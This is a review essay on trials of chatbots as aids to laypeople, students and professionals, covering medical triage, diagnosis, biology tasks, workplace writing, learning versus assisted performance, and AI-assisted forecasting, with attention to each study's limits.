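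Asking a second model in a fresh conversation can remove the influence of what the user said in the first, as it did for Brooks. It can't remove errors that both models learned from the same sources, and the user may repeat her own mistake when she describes the problem. If the homeowner tells both chatbots that her house stands on clay when it stands on chalk, their agreement about the foundations will be very weak evidence that they are right. She could also fix a gauge across the crack and read it every month. After a year she would know whether the crack was growing without trusting the surveyor or either chatbot, but she might have to decide about the repairs long before then.

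## Whether a chatbot enables laypeople to do expert tasks

People who can't judge a chatbot's answer might still do well by following it. Researchers have tested this by giving people a model and a task from outside their profession. In some trials, beginners with a model matched or beat experts. But in a large trial with the general public, people with a model did no better than people with a search engine, and did worse on one measure.

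### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each read one or two of ten descriptions of a medical problem, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each one, they chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action in each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

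When the models received the whole description and the questions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2% of the time.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, so the models did not improve performance on either measure. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

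The transcripts show that correct information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when they were given the whole description. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

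Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if people had picked from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other two models, yet its users named relevant conditions least often.

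The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too worried to think clearly. The conditions were common, so people may have recognized them or found them easily on a health website. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for rarer diseases.

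### Medical students and unfamiliar diseases

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) used harder cases. They gave 68 German medical students three descriptions of patients with inflammatory diseases. Half the students could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as websites and books, while the other half could not use ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. In the first case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with ChatGPT found the diagnosis and nobody in the control group did.

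The students also did better than ChatGPT alone, which was right 71.6% of the time. This is synergy, but the difference was only six diagnoses out of 102, and it came entirely from the second case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT diagnosed her correctly only 17.6% of the time and usually suggested a juvenile form of arthritis instead. Students were right about her 52.9% of the time after consulting ChatGPT, down from 73.5% before. On the other two cases together, they did somewhat worse than ChatGPT.

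Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct diagnosis. This was a good way to test the suggestion, but only someone who knew the disease had an age limit would think of it.

Using ChatGPT raised the students' average confidence from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10. The new average was close to their actual accuracy. But before they used it, their more confident diagnoses were more often right, and afterwards confidence no longer predicted which diagnoses were right.

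### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials of biology tasks in 2025 gave opposite results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with models were about four times as accurate. Experts had worked on four of the sets without models, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

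The comparison with experts may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, though each did many of them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks on a series of tasks in a physical laboratory, without human guidance. About half could use leading models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, which is not a significant difference. Only nine people completed these tasks, so the trial can't rule out a large effect on completing them, in either direction.

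### Workers in another occupation

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI lets employees do the work of colleagues in other occupations. Their experiment had employees at IG, a British financial technology company, plan an article for the company's website and then write it. Some were web analysts, who regularly write such articles. Others were marketing specialists, who do related work, or data scientists and software developers, whose work is very different. The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools.

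Without AI, the web analysts planned better articles than the marketing and technology specialists. With AI, the differences were no longer statistically significant. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that marketing specialists with AI wrote articles about as good as the web analysts', but technology specialists with the same tools did not.

Interviews suggested that the technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. They made articles too short for search engines and cut marketing language and passages that invite readers to act. One data scientist admitted he hadn't understood what the AI was doing and had "added random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. In this case, the specialists would probably have done better to change less.

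According to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the experiment included only 12 web analysts and 26 marketing specialists. With so few people, a real difference between two groups could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so AI may not have completely closed the gap in planning.

### Knowing what to tell the model

The public in Bean and colleagues' trial did badly with GPT-4o, while the medical students did well with it. The age of the model therefore can't explain the difference, but the way each group used it might. Roemer and colleagues gave the students a prepared prompt, told them to enter the complete case, and asked anyone who left something out to do it again, whereas the public had to decide for themselves what to mention.

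Doctors ask for the details they need rather than leaving patients to decide what to mention. A patient with a headache may not know that it matters whether the pain came on suddenly, but a doctor will ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases.

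*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can do the same. The study recruited 13,917 people with symptoms through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned each to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information. The researchers could check accuracy only for people who also reported a diagnosis from a health professional. For these people, the four chatbots that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-guided one, counting a chatbot as correct if its five suggestions included the professional's diagnosis. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that followed the standard questions doctors learn and those that chose their own.

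This is good evidence that ordinary users leave out information a model could have used. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's suggestions, not what users concluded from them. If users chose among five suggestions as badly as Bean and colleagues' participants chose among two or three, they would lose much of the improvement.

### Knowing which answer to accept

People seem to need more than prior knowledge to use a model well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians worked through up to six cases. Those with a model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

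*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw answers from a model that cited medical documents and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They might have corrected a few by reconsidering their answers without the model, but the study didn't test this.

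The medical trials in the table measured different things, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The control group's figure in the first row is an estimate from the odds, and the last figure for the dermatology study comes from the 192 questions that three physicians rated.

| Trial | Users | Without the model (%) | With the model (%) | Model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues (naming a condition) | General public | about 47 | under 34.5 | 94.9 |
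| Roemer and colleagues | Medical students | 32.4 | 77.5 | 71.6 |
| Physician trial of 2024 | Physicians | 74 | 76 | about 90 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | 70.8 | 82.6 | about 88 |

The physicians might have gained more if they had accepted more good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer only 64% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. They were far from accepting everything the model suggested, but they sometimes rejected good advice and sometimes abandoned correct answers.

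Citations affected both. Physicians kept their own correct answer 92% of the time when they thought none of the citations supported the model's wrong one, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought at least one did. These percentages rest on just 25 and 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't randomly assign convincing citations, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to reject anyway. Still, even specialists who read the sources can apparently find support in them for a wrong answer.

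A stronger test is to plant errors at random, as in the trial of 44 physicians described by NEJM Clinician. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the errors affected three of the six cases. Physicians who received them scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups scored equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the three with errors was about 28 points.

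Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and radiologists might react differently to a written explanation.

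Prior knowledge therefore explains part of the disagreement between the trials. It helps people describe a problem and reject bad suggestions, and the technology specialists at IG seem to have lacked the knowledge to recognize good ones. But the 2024 trial shows that prior knowledge doesn't guarantee a benefit. People who know little can also do well if they give the model the whole problem and its answers are usually right, as in the computer-based biology tasks. An experiment could separate the two uses of knowledge by having some members of the public paste in a complete description of a medical case and others describe the case in their own words. If the first group still chose the wrong condition, judging the answer would be the main difficulty.

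### Skill that words don't convey

The biology trials used models from about the same period, so the age of the models can't easily explain why novices gained so much on a computer and so little in the laboratory. A plausible explanation is that laboratory work requires physical skill. A model can describe how to handle delicate material, but a novice has to learn by practice how the material should look and feel, and may not notice a mistake in time to ask about it. This is called tacit knowledge because people who have it find it hard to put into words.

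The two trials don't prove this explanation, because they differed in more than whether the work was hands-on. The laboratory work took weeks, and one failure could prevent someone from completing the core tasks, whereas a wrong answer in the computer trial didn't affect a novice's other answers. A fairer comparison would have novices plan a procedure on a computer and then carry it out. If models improved the plans but not the results, a lack of physical skill would be the likely reason.

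Physical skill also can't explain the other failures, since naming a medical condition or writing a marketing article doesn't depend on it. The technology specialists may have lacked another kind of tacit knowledge, an experienced writer's sense of what makes readers act. Candelon and Bojinov suggest this is why AI helped more with planning, which follows a template, than with writing, which requires many small judgements.

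### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now old. Those models already named a relevant condition from a complete description about 95% of the time, so newer ones have little room to improve at that. They have more room to improve at asking the user questions, recommending what to do, and presenting one clear conclusion instead of several possibilities.

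ChatGPT's advice about where to seek care had improved unevenly by early 2026. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, although models trained to reason had improved at recognizing problems that people could treat themselves.

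OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how urgently the feature told people to seek care. According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, ChatGPT Health advised waiting for an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to be less urgent when the description mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms, as a real patient's relatives may well do.

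Part of this failure may come from how researchers test the models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues this after testing newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in different formats. In one format, the models received realistic patient messages and could answer freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. This is closer to ordinary use, but the study still had no patients who had to understand the answer and act on it.

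No trial seems to have repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with the models of late 2026. Researchers have tested current models, but mostly without human users. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models on 50 written emergency cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared three current models' answers to questions about breathing problems. High scores in such tests would not show that the models help laypeople, because the older models also scored well on their own but did worse when people used them. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, but these named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants,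 and so overstated how well people would do.

In a study published in October 2026, 98 real patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to a Google chatbot up to five days before seeing a doctor. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients would have understood their problem just as well after using a search engine.

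## Whether people learn from a chatbot or only perform better while they have it

The trials of expert tasks mostly measured performance, meaning what people could do while they had a chatbot. Learning is a lasting change in what a person can do, and it can be measured only by having her try a similar task later without help. A learner driver may get through town perfectly while her instructor calls out every gear change, but neither of them will know what she has learned until she drives without his prompts.

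Whether learning or performance matters more depends on why someone is doing the task. A company that needs a report may care only about the report, while a teacher assigns an essay so that students learn from writing it. Microsoft (2025), in a review of research on AI in formal education, also separates the needs of schools from those of industry, where researchers first looked for gains in productivity. Such gains can disappear when people lose access to the tool. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants' new abilities did not last once they lost access, and Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

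### Why ease can feel like understanding

A student who reads a worked solution to an equation can follow each step. In an exam she has to think of the steps herself, and reading has given her little practice at that. If she had tried the problem first and got stuck, she would have found out which step she didn't know. When she reads a clear explanation instead, she doesn't find this out, so she may think she can solve such problems herself because the solution was easy to follow.

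Effort can instead make people underestimate how much they learn. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared polished physics lectures with classes in which students worked on problems covering the same material. Students learned more from working on the problems but felt that they had learned less. A chatbot that answers every question immediately and in good prose resembles the polished lecture.

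### A school trial of two tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a leading American science journal in 2025) describes the best-known trial of learning with a chatbot. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and they then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

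The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had their textbook and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had different hidden instructions. These included the correct solution, common mistakes and a rule never to give the full solution away. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. GPT Base would usually just solve it. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask what the pupil had tried and, if she hadn't started, what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

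In the table, each tool's score is the textbook group's average plus the tool's estimated effect. Scores are percentages of available marks and come from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the textbook group. On the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, a loss of 5.4 points out of 100 (95% interval roughly 1 to 10), while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group. Someone who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base helped pupils learn, and would have greatly overestimated the benefit of GPT Tutor.

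GPT Base was also right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Its mistakes lowered the pupils' practice scores, but its faulty reasoning had no detectable effect on how they did on the matching exam problems. If pupils had been studying its methods, the faulty ones should have lowered their exam scores too. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were mostly copying, and the chat records support this, since the most common opening messages were the text of the question and a request for the answer. The trial can't show how much each of GPT Tutor's safeguards contributed, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from.

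Pupils misjudged how much the tools had helped them. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the textbook group. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. Pupils in both AI groups also said they would give up two to four more minutes of exam time to have AI help. This is weaker evidence of misjudgement, because help that raised practice scores so much might well be worth a few minutes in an exam.

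The trial covered one subject at one school with a model that is now old, and pupils took the exam straight after practising. Sungu, one of the researchers, says in Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026) that GPT Tutor relied on "fairly simple prompt engineering". Its failure to raise exam scores therefore doesn't show that a better tutor would fail too.

### Giving up sooner

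AI assistance can harm adults' unaided performance within a quarter of an hour. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and analysed data from 1,058. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to work on alone. They could skip any problem.

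| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI (%) | Solved, never had AI (%) | Skipped, after AI (%) | Skipped, never had AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could solve enough by asking the AI. In the improved design, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions that disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant.

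The evidence that people gave up more readily is less consistent. The difference in skipping was not significant in the improved fractions experiment, the largest of the three. Participants' pay also didn't depend on right answers, so they lost no money by skipping. Someone sitting an exam or trying to finish a job might persist longer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. They add that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. But missed practice could explain the lower scores without any change in motivation. While the AI users were getting answers from it, the control group worked through the same problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake. If that explains the gap, the AI users missed a chance to improve rather than losing an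 ability they already had.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%. Like the control group, they had worked without its help, so their higher score suggests that a different kind of person chose to ignore it. Such a difference could also partly explain the score of those who asked for hints, although the groups had scored similarly at the start.

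All this happened in one sitting, so the researchers don't know whether the deficit would have lasted until the next day. They cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting deficit.

### Programmers learning a new tool

The question behind the Turkish exam also applies to work, because people often learn a skill by using it on the job. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. All of them programmed in Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio. Half had a chatbot running GPT-4o that could produce the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

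Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The "17%" in its headline result is therefore a difference in percentage points, though the paper's figure of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz comes to about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

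The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score (%) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39 | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35 | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24 | 31 |
| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 86 | 24 |
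| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65 | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. People who asked only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The groups are very small, and the 86% comes from two people. The programmers also chose their own methods, so the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask questions.

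The programmers judged their learning more accurately than the Turkish pupils did, since the programmers who worked without AI reported learning more. Shen and Tamkin expected a greater loss of learning with coding agents, which require less thought about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

An experiment with logic puzzles comes closer to isolating effort. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people used clues to put six objects in order before, during and after a period when some could buy help. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. People who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference once the researchers controlled for this thinking time and initial ability. AI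 users' scores during the assisted period also overstated how well they would later do alone.

The randomized part of the experiment gave weaker results. Correct placements per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI and by 1.32 in the group with the cheapest help, but chance could easily explain the difference. Final accuracy was the same in every group, though people who had had cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had worked without AI. The evidence linking effort to improvement is therefore mostly correlational, and people who enjoy puzzles may both think for longer and improve faster.

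### Ten years of homework

Trials last for minutes or weeks, so they can't show what happens when millions of students have a chatbot for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, between 2015 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so the study compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move points on the screen.

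Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who presumably had less freedom to use a chatbot.

To test whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers looked at the same platform's placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student may take. Some students take it with a proctor supervising, and others take it alone. If students had really become quicker, they should have been quicker in both settings. But the time spent on word problems, again relative to graph problems, fell by 11.6% without a proctor and not at all with one. This is strong evidence that unsupervised students were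 getting outside help, most likely from AI.

The researchers then examined whether students answered correctly, using only questions that the platform had assigned at random. With a proctor present, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. This estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and its 95% interval is a fall of 2% to 44%. Without a proctor, the odds rose by 85%.

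Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain both the fall and the rise, which they describe as cognitive surrender on the scale of a population. However, the two changes could have separate causes. Students who use AI in an unsupervised test will get more answers right whether or not AI has affected what they know. Something else could have made students worse at word problems in particular under supervision, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, since the records of correct answers begin only in 2020. The researchers found no such trend before ChatGPT, but they had little more than two years of earlier records to check. The homework and placement records also cover different groups of students, so nobody can check whether a student who copied homework later failed a test.

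Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company has an interest in how schools regard outside chatbots, and the paper recommends more problems that are hard for chatbots, which ALEKS already offers. These ties don't justify dismissing the results, but they make an independent check more important.

### Trials in which students learned more

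*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reported almost the opposite result to the Turkish trial. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students studied one topic in class and another at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, and the two halves of the course swapped methods after a week. The teachers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and told it to take students through one step at a time. Students gained more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, typically in less time. The comparison was demanding because the class already used the problem-solving methods that had beaten lectures in the 2019 study. But the students took the test soon after studying, and part of the benefit may have come from working at their own pace.

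People can learn from a chatbot even when it gives them full solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared 274 people who practised mathematics with worked solutions from ChatGPT, worked solutions from human tutors or no help. The learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help, and the gains with ChatGPT and with human tutors did not differ significantly.

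*Applications of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Chatbots in University Level Dental Education* describes a trial by Yilmaz and colleagues in which 110 dental students made diagnoses from X-rays. After a wrong diagnosis, half received a study guide written by GPT-4o on what they had missed, while the others were told only that they were wrong. Scores on a 15-question test improved by 3.6 points with the guides and 1.3 without. A good textbook chapter might have helped as much, but the students did have to commit to a diagnosis before getting any help.

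The largest favourable trial, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, on a setting called Guided Learning, which favours questions over answers. Teachers planned each lesson, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice as large as the estimate.

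Google and Fab AI equate the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress. The figure is large partly because it implies that pupils in comparable countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm set the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,423 pupils had complete results, about a fifth fewer than had enrolled. Pupils who used Gemini also got computers or tablets, worked in pairs and had a new style of lesson, and some of the gain may be due to these changes.

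Gemini gave direct solutions in only about 2% of its messages. Pupils' requests for solutions also fell, from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Google is running similar trials in other countries, which should show whether the result depends on the setting.

### Tutors that go unused or give answers away

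Students can't learn from an AI tutor they don't use. Google and Fab AI report that when a new tool or programme is voluntary, researchers often find that only about 5% of people take it up. The teachers in Sierra Leone had built Gemini into their lessons, and 69% of their pupils used it for at least the 12 hours requested.

Telling a chatbot to act as a tutor doesn't guarantee that it will teach. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base's hidden instructions were to tutor the pupil but also to follow her instructions carefully, and it usually gave her the solution when she asked. The resulting loss on the exam, about 0.2 standard deviations, was nearly as large as the gain in Sierra Leone and would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile.

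Averages over many studies are more favorable. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* pools 29 studies and finds a benefit of *g* = 0.61. This average measures learning only to the extent that students took the final tests without AI. Some of the studies were also quasi-experiments, which don't assign students to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

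### What separates gains from losses

Whether students learn from a chatbot most plausibly depends on whether they still have to do the thinking that the lesson was meant to exercise. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base removed the need for that thinking, and GPT Tutor largely restored it. The dental students had to make a diagnosis before they received help, and the programmers who asked only about concepts still had to write the code. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* likewise argues that AI can support learning when it is designed not to substitute its answers for the student's own.

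Withholding answers is not enough, however, since GPT Tutor prevented a loss but produced no gain. Accuracy probably matters too, because GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor both had correct solutions to work from, while GPT Base was wrong half the time. Teachers may matter even more, because they decide when pupils use the tool and can notice when a pair has learned nothing. But the trials compared here differed in country, subject, model and length. A better test would give every class the same model and lesson and vary only whether pupils could see the answer immediately, after one attempt or never.

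Students who are already doing well also tend to benefit more. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more. In the 29 pooled studies, the benefit was *g* = 0.86 for students who were good at managing their own studies and 0.28 for those who weren't. In Turkey, AI narrowed the differences between pupils during practice but not in the exam, so a teacher who looks only at homework may think that weaker pupils are catching up when they are not.

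### Does unaided skill matter if the tool stays?

The pupils in Turkey took their exam without the chatbot they had practised with, but most adults can keep using theirs. If the tool is always available, then on the extended-mind view it is part of the user's mind, and an exam without it tests only the rest. A programmer who knows little about Trio may never need to learn more while a chatbot is there to help.

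One reply is that people need the skill to catch the tool's mistakes. The importance of that skill depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the user notices and corrects a share *d* of its errors without spoiling any right answers. The final accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*. With a tool as unreliable as GPT Base (*a* = 0.51), a user whose *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.4 goes from 80% accuracy to 71%. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the same loss of skill lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Better models therefore weaken this argument for routine work, but it remains strong where a single error can do great harm or where the remaining errors fall in the hardest cases.

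Another reply is that some skills are steps towards others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but that a child who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. This argument doesn't depend on the tool being wrong or unavailable. It applies much more to a twelve-year-old than to an experienced programmer, who has already learned the general ideas and needs only the details of a new library.

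The trials can't settle the matter because they took the chatbot away at the end. Researchers could test it directly by teaching one group with a chatbot and another without, then letting both use the same chatbot on a harder problem than any they had practised. If the two groups did equally well, the lost skill would matter little for that kind of work. If those who had learned without the chatbot did better, unaided skill would be worth having even for people who always plan to use one.

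## Where chatbots have measurably improved reasoning

The best evidence that chatbots can improve reasoning comes from tasks whose answers can be checked independently of the user's opinion, such as forecasting events or writing proofs.

### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to predict six numbers, such as how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December 2023. They collected the forecasts on 21 November, more than five weeks before the answers existed, so nobody could look them up. Unlike Ming in her forecasting pilot, they randomly assigned the kind of help each person got.

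Two of the three chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The careful one was told to act like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from the base rate (how often similar things had happened), adjust for the particular case and state its uncertainty. The overconfident one was told to neglect base rates and sound surer than it should. The control group had a much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

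The table shows the error of each assistant's own forecast, followed by the average error of the people in each group. Schoenegger and colleagues scaled the errors to make them comparable across questions, and lower is better.

| Question | Careful assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone | Error, control group | Error, with careful | Error, with overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of US transport shares | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
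| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Price of a dollar in roubles | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
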